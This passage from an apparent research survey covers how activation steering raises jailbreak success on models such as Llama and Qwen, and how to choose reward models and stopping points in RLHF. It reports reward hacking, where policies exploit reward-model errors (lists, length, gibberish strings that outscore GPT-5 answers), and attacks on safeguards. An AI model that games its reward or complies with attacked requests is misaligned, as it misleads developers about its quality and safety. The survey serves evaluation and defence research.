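These safety tests used plain harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé III later attacked a version of this method, partial orthogonalization, and its safety fell by 9 to 25 points on three of their models. In the threshold model, both results could occur if the repaired intervention leaves the scores of plain harmful requests alone but still lowers the scores of anything that resembles a harmless request, including disguised harmful ones. At *a* = 1.5, compliance with plain harmful requests would stay at 0.1%, while compliance with attacked requests would still rise to 84%. Without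 a rise in plain harmful compliance to limit it, the selection rule would favor ever stronger steering, because the clean score would keep improving. At *a* = 3, the model would answer over 99% of attacked requests.

To repair steering, Li and Kasneci search for a direction to remove, using both plain harmful requests and three attacked forms of them. Removing it must leave the steered output nearly unchanged on prompts about the intended trait and must not increase refusals of harmless requests.

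The table gives attack success rates at a coefficient of 1, averaged over three traits, plain requests and six kinds of attack.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid 13% to 45% of the increase, while removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it, and in some cases more than all of it. The benefit carried over to three attacks that the search had not used. Averaged over the three traits, the repaired vectors never raised the success rate by more than five points over the unsteered model, for any model, attack or coefficient. The increase for a single trait could be larger. At a coefficient of 1.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, the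 repaired corrigibility vector raised one attack's success rate by 12.5 points, compared with 47.2 for the original vector.

In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the search's limit on refusing harmless requests raised the refusal rate on suspicious-looking ones by 13 points, and dropping both search limits raised the rate by 50. Each vector needs its own search, which takes about 90 minutes on one high-end chip for the smaller models. When Li and Kasneci averaged the directions learned for three traits and removed that average from a sycophancy vector, the rise in attack success fell only from 10.6 points to 4.7.

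It isn't clear that this repair would work for a vector meant to reduce overrefusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, the original vectors happened to reduce refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests by an average of 4.1 points, while the repaired vectors reduced them by only 0.6. Losing this side effect doesn't matter if the goal is to change some other trait, but reducing these refusals would be the whole purpose of an overrefusal vector. Results on Qwen2.5-7B don't settle the question because that model refused only 1.2% of these requests to begin with.

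Xiong and colleagues' mixed-data repair leaves the same doubt, because they tested it on a model with almost no overrefusal to fix.

### Which costs plain requests reveal

The studies differ widely in how much of the damage plain harmful requests would have revealed. The table lists increases in attack success rates, except in the last row, which gives average losses in safety score.

| Steering | Model | Change on plain requests | Change under attack |
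|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance vector (Xiong and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 32 points | 20 points |
| JSON vector (Xiong and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B | 11.5 points | 11.8 points |
| Three traits, coefficient 1.5 (Li and Kasneci) | Llama-3.1-8B | 24.4 points | 23.8 points |
| Three traits, coefficient 1.5 (Li and Kasneci) | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.2 points | 29.0 points |
| Three traits, coefficient 1.5 (Li and Kasneci) | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 points | 16.2 points |
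| Overrefusal methods (Goyal and Daumé III) | Four models | 1 point | 16 points |

In the first three rows, steering weakens safety on plain requests at least about as much as it does under attack. The threshold model can explain this in two ways. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the attack already worked 73% to 77% of the time before steering, so steering had little room to raise its success rate. On unsteered Llama-3.1-8B, the attacks hardly worked at all. Attacked requests were about as far from the threshold as plain ones, so steering affected both about equally.

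The gap is widest where a model reliably refuses plain requests but attacks already work some of the time. On unsteered Qwen2.5-7B, 2.4% of plain harmful requests succeeded, against 11% to 44% of attacked ones, depending on the attack. Steering raised the plain rate to 4.4%, a shift of 0.27 standard deviations in the threshold model. The same shift would raise the attacked rates by 9 points on average, but they rose by 16. Distance from the threshold seems to account for a little over half of the rise, and steering apparently shifts attacked requests further than plain ones. This estimate is rough because it depends on a two-point change in the plain rate.

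A developer could detect some of these costs with better tests on plain requests. To reliably distinguish 2.4% from 4.4%, they would need about 1,300 harmful requests per version if each version answered a separate set. Measuring how close the model comes to complying could take far fewer requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues do this by comparing the probability that an answer starts with a typical refusal word to the probability that it starts with anything else. In the threshold model, steering at *a* = 1.5 cuts the average score of plain harmful requests from 3 to 1.5, a drop that 100 requests would show clearly.

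Neither test would have helped on Gemma-2-2B, where Goyal and Daumé III's steering slightly improved safety on plain requests. Testing more plain requests would only have made the developer more confident in the steered version.

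## Choosing a reward model by its accuracy on held-out preferences

In the steering studies, researchers had to attack a model to find out how robust it was. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training itself works something like an attack, because it pushes the language model toward responses the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly. Yet developers usually choose a reward model by how well it ranks ordinary responses.

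### Training a reward model and measuring its accuracy

The training data are comparisons. Each consists of a prompt x, a response y⁺ that people preferred and a response y⁻ that they rejected. The reward model r gives each response a score, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y⁺ preferred) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

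Training minimizes the average of −log P(y⁺ preferred) over the comparisons. If the preferred response scores two points higher than the rejected one, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

The loss depends only on differences in score between responses to the same prompt. It doesn't directly constrain the scores of kinds of responses that never appear in the data.

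Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher, so guessing gives 50%. For most prompts, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one good response and three bad ones, and counts the reward model as correct only if the good one scores highest, so guessing gives 25%. Both accuracies are clean scores, because nobody wrote the responses to fool the reward model.

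### How training finds the errors

Developers use a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called PPO, the developer updates the language model (the policy) to increase

average reward − λ · KL(policy ‖ initial policy).

The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from where it started, and λ sets the penalty for moving.

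Both methods favor responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose a response's score is its true quality, with a standard deviation of 1, plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both are normally distributed, the reward model ranks random pairs correctly 85% of the time. The highest score among 16 responses is then 1.97 points above average, but that response's quality is only 1.58 points above average. The other 0.39 is error, another case of the optimizer's curse.

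That loss is mild because the errors are small and evenly spread. If one response in 10,000 were instead worthless but scored ten points too high, accuracy would fall by at most 0.02 percentage points, and a test on 1,000 pairs would have an 82% chance of containing no such response. Best-of-16 sampling would draw one on about 0.16% of prompts. Reinforcement learning can do much more damage, because training makes the policy more likely to repeat such a response once it has produced one.

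### How well accuracy predicts the result

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested the link between accuracy and policy quality with ten reward models. All ten started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but each learned from data with a different share of the preference labels flipped. Each reward model served in turn as the gold reward, which stands for true quality, while the other nine served as proxy rewards for training, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs.

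The rank correlation between a proxy reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. On the benchmark's safety prompts alone, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.53. Policies trained with similarly accurate reward models could still differ considerably in quality.

Wen and colleagues also report a measure closer to the developer's decision, the mean reciprocal rank of the policy trained with the most accurate proxy. It equals 1 if that policy is always the best and 0.5 if it is always second. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, whereas a random pick from nine would average about 0.31. Choosing by accuracy clearly helped in this experiment.

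The experiment may make accuracy look more useful than it usually is, though. The ten reward models differed mainly in how noisy their labels were, and label noise probably harms both accuracy and training. Real candidates also differ in their data and underlying models, and these differences can affect policies in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

How well accuracy predicts results also depends on which responses are compared. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted PPO results best when the preferred response was among the best available and the rejected one was middling. For best-of-n, comparisons between middling and poor responses worked better. They suggest that PPO pushes the policy further toward high scores than best-of-n does, so it depends more on the reward model ranking high-scoring responses correctly.

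Malik and colleagues found a similar divide between the two uses on a larger scale. They scored 113 reward models on their benchmark, then used each to pick the best of 16 responses on tests of math, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tests.

They then trained a policy with PPO using 17 of the reward models. The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones, as long as they suited the policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had started from different models. For example, reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the policy, a version of Tulu 3, despite top benchmark scores and even though both families descend from the same base model.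 Results were also worse when the prompts used to train the reward model didn't match those used to train the policy.

Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers who plan to use PPO to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of downloading the highest-scoring one.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

Accuracy can't guide the choice when the candidates are tied. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) produced 25 reward models with similar accuracy by pretraining five copies of a language model with different random seeds and fine-tuning each copy five times. They repeated this for three tasks and three model sizes, and chose each reward model's checkpoint on validation data. For the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on a summarization task (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on a helpful dialogue task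 (standard deviation 0.6 points).

Despite these near-identical scores, the reward models often disagreed about which summary was best. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and only 26% of the time if they didn't.

Each reward model also gave inflated scores to the summaries it selected. Picking the best of 64 summaries raised the average score by 2.21 points when the same model did the picking and the scoring, but by only 1.68 points, or 24% less, when reward models with different pretraining did the scoring. The gap was also 24% for the best of two, as expected if the errors are evenly spread like those in the first example above. The true inflation may be larger, since all the reward models were trained on the same comparisons and probably share some errors.

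Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement between the reward models, especially when λ was small. This is the underspecification described earlier, but here training steers the policy toward responses on which the reward models disagree.

One remedy is to combine several reward models into an ensemble instead of choosing one, so that a response needs high scores from most of them. Eisenstein and colleagues tried ensembles of five, using the mean score, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. On summarization with best-of-64, summaries selected with a single large reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. Averaging five models that shared a pretraining seed raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. The second kind of ensemble takes much more compute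 because it requires pretraining five models.

Ensembles also helped in reinforcement learning but did not remove the problem. With the smallest reward models on the dialogue task, lowering λ from 0.05 to 0.025 cut the final quality score from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single reward model and from 1.75 to 1.22 for the ensemble with varied pretraining.

The remaining failures came from errors that all the reward models in the ensemble shared. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length in one task, and in another, which rewarded factual consistency, they became shorter and dropped numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, so their agreement is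 not a sign that they are right.

### Accurate rankings with too little difference in score

A reward model can also produce a poor policy without overrating any response. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of the policy's own responses to a prompt are spread.

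Each update raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. If a reward model gives three responses scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, it may rank them perfectly, but the updates will be tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that as the variance of these scores shrinks, the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long.

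To test this, they took a gold reward and compressed the distances between its scores without changing their order. The resulting reward model was 100% accurate but had a variance of 0.11. They compared it with five ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Training on the perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on an ordinary reward model worked better than training on the gold reward.

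This advantage may not last. With longer training, policies trained on the less accurate proxies stopped improving sooner, and some could get worse as they exploited the proxies' errors. Razin and colleagues therefore still consider accuracy desirable. They also show that variance doesn't matter for best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. This may help explain why accuracy predicts best-of-n results much better than PPO results.

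Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because a reward model may clearly separate one policy's typical responses but give another policy's responses nearly equal scores. In further experiments with public reward models, the best reward model differed between policies.

### The cost of picking the most accurate

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the developer's actual choice. It used each of 13 public reward models to train four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, repeating every combination three times. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, served as the gold reward. It supplied the preferences for measuring accuracy and scored the policies before and after training.

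They define regret as the share of the best available improvement that a developer gives up:

regret = 100 · (best gain − gain with the chosen reward model) / best gain.

This is the selection cost as a percentage, with pressure from training replacing an outside attack. The table shows the regret from three choices, calculated from their published results. The RewardBench 2 leader is the model among the 13 with the highest official score on that benchmark.

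| Language model | Most accurate reward model | Median reward model | RewardBench 2 leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.7% | 25.9% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.7% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16.0% | 16.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.1% | 2.5% | 3.5% |

Picking the most accurate reward model worked about as well as picking the median one. The rank correlations between accuracy and improvement were 0.14, −0.11, −0.21 and 0.34 for the four language models. With only 13 reward models, none of these differs reliably from zero, and the formula in an earlier section predicts that selection does no better than chance when the correlation is near zero. Developers who chose by accuracy missed almost all of the improvement that a better choice would have given them.

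The low percentage for Qwen is slightly misleading. Qwen is a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so almost any reward model improved it by more than two points. Choosing by accuracy lost 0.07 points on Qwen, within the range of 0.05 to 0.10 lost on the other three.

Choosing by the public leaderboard was worse than picking the median reward model in all four cases. This may be partly because RewardBench 2 tests different prompts from those used in training. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts predicted the policies' improvement much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did, even though ArmoRM supplied the preferences for both.

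A reward model can be fairly accurate and still make a model trained with it much worse, as internlm2-1_8b-reward did. Its accuracy was 82.8%, sixth of the 13 and less than four points behind the leader, and it was the best one for training OLMo. But it lowered Llama-3.2-1B's gold reward by 1.95 points, while every other reward model raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. It also lowered Qwen's gold reward by 0.97 points. When a GPT model compared Llama-3.2-1B's responses from before and after training, it chose the ones from after training only 0.9% of the time.

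A developer could not have foreseen this from ordinary accuracy. On a fixed set of comparisons, a reward model has the same accuracy whichever language model it will train, so choosing by accuracy gives the same reward model for all four.

The gold reward is itself a reward model, so these regrets partly reflect ArmoRM's preferences. When Shang and colleagues used a Skywork reward model as the gold reward instead, the best proxy for Llama-3.2-1B was another Skywork model, and choosing by accuracy had a regret of only about 5%, less than the variation between repeated runs. Under the GPT judge, however, accuracy was an even worse guide for Llama-3.2-3B. The most accurate of the 13 reward models produced the lowest win rate, 64.6%, and the least accurate produced the highest, 76.9%.

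These experiments measure general response quality. They don't test whether the trained models refuse harmful requests or resist jailbreaks, so the regrets are weak evidence of how much safety a developer would lose by choosing a reward model by its accuracy.

### Errors that help and errors that hurt

Shang and colleagues argue that accuracy predicts so little here because it weights every wrong ranking equally, although some wrong rankings do no harm and others speed up training. Their theory covers a simplified policy that responds to a single prompt.

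In one of their examples, the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad ones have a reward of −1 and share the remaining 45%. The average reward is exactly 0. In the simplest version of the theory, the push that training gives a response is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average:

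- best response: 0.05 × (1 − 0) = 0.05
- mediocre response: 0.50 × (0.8 − 0) = 0.40.

Training reinforces the mediocre response eight times as strongly as the best one. The policy soon produces the mediocre response almost every time, and the best response becomes so rare that the policy takes a very long time to recover. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay has no upper limit as the best response's starting probability approaches zero.

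Suppose a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1. The average drops to −0.9, so the best response gets a push of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the mediocre one gets −0.05. The policy moves straight to the best response. The error speeds up training but lowers the reward model's accuracy, because the model no longer ranks the mediocre response above the bad ones.

An incorrect score is usually harmless if it is below the average score of the policy's responses, because training won't push the policy toward that response. An error is harmful when it puts a bad response above that average, because the policy may settle on that response even if the reward model scores the best one higher.

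Shang and colleagues used this idea to build a harm-aware accuracy. It counts a wrong ranking as an error only if the rejected response also scores above the average of the policy's own responses to that prompt, which they estimate from ten samples. Picking the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy eliminated regret for both Llama models. Regret was 3.1% for Qwen and rose from 16.0% to 22.4% for OLMo. Average regret across the four models fell from 15.6% to 6.4%.

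That result is promising, but it comes from only four choices, and two of them account for all the improvement. The correlation between harm-aware accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was still negative for OLMo. Nor did harm-aware accuracy single out the reward model that ruined Llama-3.2-1B, which tied with another for eighth place. Shang and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation probably requires more than adjustments to ranking accuracy.

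### Gibberish that outscores good answers

The experiments so far tested reward models with policies undergoing ordinary training, but an attacker can search for errors more directly. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to find meaningless text with high scores. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the RewardBench 2 leader in the table above. The attack needed only the reward model's scores, not its weights.

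GPT-5's reference answers to 100 prompts scored 17.5 on average. The table compares them with random text and with the results of two versions of the attack. A response counts as a success if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Average score, Llama-based reward model | Success | Average score, Qwen-based reward model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
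| Random text | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Attack, version 1 | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Attack, version 2 | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

The winning texts were strings of code fragments, punctuation and words from several languages. On RewardBench 2, the same Llama-based reward model had picked the good answer in 98.4% of tests with off-topic alternatives. It also gave random gibberish low scores, and only a search guided by the model's scores found the strings it scored highly. A developer who added random gibberish to the validation set would therefore have seen the model pass.

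Other attacks use only readable text. Zhang and colleagues describe Adv-RM, a 2025 method by Bukharin and colleagues that trains an attacker to write responses that one reward model scores highly but others do not. Malik and colleagues say reward models are surprisingly brittle, citing reWordBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests them on features such as typos.

These attacks show that leading reward models have large errors that clean accuracy doesn't reveal, but not that choosing by accuracy makes those errors worse. Zhang and colleagues, for example, attacked only two reward models, both high-ranking, so their results can't show whether less accurate models are harder to fool.

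### Do errors on rare responses matter?

Shang and colleagues' theory suggests that an incorrect score should hardly affect training if the policy almost never produces the response. Such attacks use strings of code fragments, which a language model almost never writes in answer to an ordinary question.

They prove a version of this for their simplified policy. Suppose a proxy reward is wrong only on a set of responses that the initial policy produces with probability p. Training on the proxy and training on the gold reward then give nearly the same policy up to time T, with probabilities differing by at most ε in total, provided that

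p ≤ 2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T)).

Here Δ is the largest error in the reward, B limits the size of the numbers that describe each response, and T is time, which is roughly the learning rate times the number of updates. With B = 1, Δ = 2 and ε = 1%, the guarantee holds only if p is below about 1 in 2 million at T = 1 and below about 1 in 50 billion at T = 2. Each additional unit of time makes the condition about 22,000 times stricter. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so rare errors may stay harmless for longer than the formula guarantees.

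Their experiments also support the reply. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues fooled was one of the 13, and it improved all four language models. Each training run sampled about 78,000 responses. A run would produce a flawed response about eight times if its probability were 1 in 10,000, but probably never if it were 1 in 10 million, and a particular string of gibberish hundreds of tokens long is far less likely still.

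Zhang and colleagues' experiment favored the attack more than Shang and colleagues' did. Zhang and colleagues started their search among meaningless text, used a learning rate ten times as high and removed the KL penalty. In one version of their attack on the Llama-based reward model, scores stayed below those of the GPT-5 answers until the text exceeded 1,792 tokens, while Shang and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens.

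The weight of the KL penalty, λ, can determine how much harm a rare scoring error does. In the earlier example, the worthless response had a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 and a score ten points too high. The policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the total to 1. If all other responses have equal scores, this policy produces the worthless response 1.5% of the time at λ = 2, 69% at λ = 1 and almost always at λ = 0.5. A short training run may stop long before reaching these rates. Shang and colleagues used a weak penalty, with λ = 0.01, so the short runs and low learning rate probably did more than the penalty to protect their policies.

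Rarity also offers less protection when an error is tied to a feature that many responses share. In Shang and colleagues' equations, rewarding one response also raises the probability of similar ones, so rewarding responses a policy already produces can lead it to ones it would never have produced at first. Something similar happened with length and lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' policies. Both features occur in ordinary responses, but training amplified them until the policies' outputs looked very different from the preference data.

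The reply doesn't apply when responses can come from a source other than the policy. If a developer uses a reward model to rank submissions or filter outside text, an attacker can send it gibberish that the developer's own language model would be very unlikely to write.

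## Choosing how far to optimize against a reward model

After choosing a reward model, a developer must decide how far to optimize a language model against it. They do this by choosing a policy checkpoint and λ, the weight of the KL penalty, in reinforcement learning, or n in best-of-n sampling. All three settings affect how far the responses move from those of the starting model, and if the reward model is imperfect, the responses can move too far.

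### Distance from the starting model

KL divergence measures this distance. Each response that the new policy writes has one probability under the new policy and another under the starting one. The KL divergence is the average, over these responses, of the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and ln 10, or about 2.3, if the new policy is ten times as likely as the starting one to write each of its responses.

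Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's weights alone, but it still changes which responses users see. Researchers usually calculate its divergence as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes as an upper bound. Sixteen samples give a KL of 1.8, and 1,000 samples give 5.9.

### Why more held-out prompts don't help

One way to choose a checkpoint is to run each one on prompts not used in training and keep the one with the highest average reward. This can catch a policy that has learned tricks specific to the training prompts. But if the reward model overrates long answers, it will overrate them on new prompts too.

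*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) separates three possible sources of error in such a score. Sampling error comes from testing on a limited number of prompts and responses. Reward shift error comes from the reward model being wrong about the new policy's responses. The third error comes from approximating the KL penalty.

Testing on more prompts reduces only the sampling error. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the developer tests each checkpoint on 10,000 prompts with one response per prompt. If we ignore the KL penalty, Tang and colleagues' bound on the sampling error is 0.040 when choosing among 20 checkpoints and 0.046 when choosing among 200.

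The bound on reward shift error is the reward model's typical error on its own training distribution, times a multiplier that grows as the policy moves away from that distribution. For best-of-n, the multiplier is n/√(2n − 1) if the preference data came from the starting model. A typical error of 0.1 could become as much as 0.29 with 16 samples and 0.86 with 147. These are worst cases, but using more held-out prompts would not reduce them.

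Waiting for the reward to level off before stopping can be too late. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true quality may start to fall while the proxy reward is still improving.

### Measuring the rise and fall

To find out when quality falls, researchers need a separate judgment of many thousands of responses, which is expensive to get from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

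With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward closely followed two curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The gold reward of the starting model is set to zero. The number α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. Both depend on the reward model and the method.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. For simplicity, suppose also that the proxy reward rises by one point for each unit of d.

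| Samples (n) | d | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, or about 150 samples. A developer who chose n by the proxy reward would take as many samples as their compute allowed, and at 22,000 they would lose a quarter of the possible gain. Smaller errors in n matter little, since any n from 30 to 1,000 achieves at least 95% of the maximum.

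For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), which makes it harder to predict. With the same α and β, a 10% increase in β moves the best-of-n peak about 9% closer to the starting model and the reinforcement learning peak about 30% closer. The curve is also fairly flat near this peak, so a developer who stopped at the old peak would lose about 8% of the achievable gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than one fitted to all the data afterward.

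Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Ordinary noise in the reward model can't explain the fall, because in the previous section's example with normally distributed errors, taking more samples would always have improved quality.

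### What the KL penalty does

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the KL penalty had about the same effect on quality as stopping early. At a given KL distance from the starting model, the penalty raised proxy reward but did not measurably improve gold reward. A developer who used proxy reward to compare penalty settings at equal KL would therefore mistake the higher score for better quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to other training settings.

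A KL limit that works for one method may not suit another. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n to improve quality, and much more before quality began to fall. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The limit may carry over better between policies of different sizes. When Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both.

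Developers can also move the peak by collecting new preference data during training. If they split training into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd·log k and a peak k times as far from the starting model. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds.

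### How the curves have held up

Later work supports parts of this picture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fit these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Developers who use these methods therefore still need to choose a stopping point.

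Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) ),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. The √K part matches the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the preference data contain too little information to support further improvement, and more optimization risks making the policy worse.

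The test of the log M part used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy's best n was measured on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gain, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. The first two are too close for this proxy's results to settle the exact formula, but the results do show that the returns from extra data diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

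Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL limit in line with log M. Since best-of-n has a KL of about log n − 1, ten times as many comparisons would justify at most about ten times as many samples. They tested best-of-n and an idealized version of reinforcement learning that reweights existing responses, but did not train policies or use human preferences.

### Finding the peak with gold scores

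The most direct stopping rule is to collect gold scores at each setting and stop when they fall. If gold scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each setting, detecting the drop from 1.00 to 0.75 in the example above takes about 130 responses per setting for the drop to equal two standard errors. Detecting a drop of 0.05 takes about 3,200. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* checks 10% of the samples during training against a gold reward. With 512 samples per step and 600 steps, that is about 31,000 checks, which is cheap if a model does the scoring but expensive if people do.

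*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. Its method, HedgeTune, estimates this threshold using proxy and gold scores for only one set of responses.

HedgeTune first converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. Best-of-n selects a response at percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), so a developer can calculate the expected gold reward for any n without generating new samples. HedgeTune then looks for the n at which the slope of this expected reward is zero:

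∫ r(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0,

where r(u) is the gold reward at percentile u and the integral runs from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose a response's true quality equals its proxy percentile, except that the top 5% of responses by proxy score are worthless. This reward model still ranks about 90% of random pairs correctly. The expected quality with n samples is n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1), which peaks at 0.62 with four samples and is below 0.01 with 100. The developer could not detect this decline from held-out accuracy.

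Khalaf and colleagues also apply the method to soft best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring response but sometimes picks a lower one. In a simulation with 60,000 responses to one prompt, they made the proxy misleading for only the top 5%. Tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 samples onward. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxies on labels from a larger "gold" reward model and compared methods on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. When the gold reward rose and then fell, the tuned settings avoided the fall. For proxies that always conflicted with the gold reward, the best choice was to use the starting model unchanged.

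According to their theorem, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once, which would mean that any turning point a developer finds is the only one. This claim is too broad. If the true reward is u − 1.776u² + 0.924u³, for example, the expected reward rises until n = 2, falls until about n = 10 and then rises again. A developer should therefore plot the whole curve before relying on a single turning point.

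### Stopping without gold scores

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for signs of over-optimization inside the reward model. They train it to compress each response into a short list of numbers that keeps only what predicts human preferences. They then compare the policy's responses with the starting model's in this compressed form.

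The comparison uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a response is from the average relative to how much the starting model's responses normally vary. A response counts as an outlier if less than 1% of the starting model's responses would be expected to be that far from the average. Miao and colleagues propose stopping training early when the share of outliers rises.

They tested the signal on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The share of outliers stayed low early in training, then rose sharply with ordinary reward models. GPT-4 also preferred the later policies' responses less often. Responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model were consistently outliers.

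This rule needs no gold scores during training, but it requires the special reward model and a set of responses from the starting model. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's activations were not a reliable sign of exploitation. A policy could also improve in ways that make its responses unusual, or exploit an error without making them unusual, so developers would still need an independent check on quality.

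*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) examined the policy's activations instead, and found that signs of reward hacking often appeared there before they appeared in the output. It tested this on a single reward-hacking benchmark, for monitoring responses rather than choosing a checkpoint.

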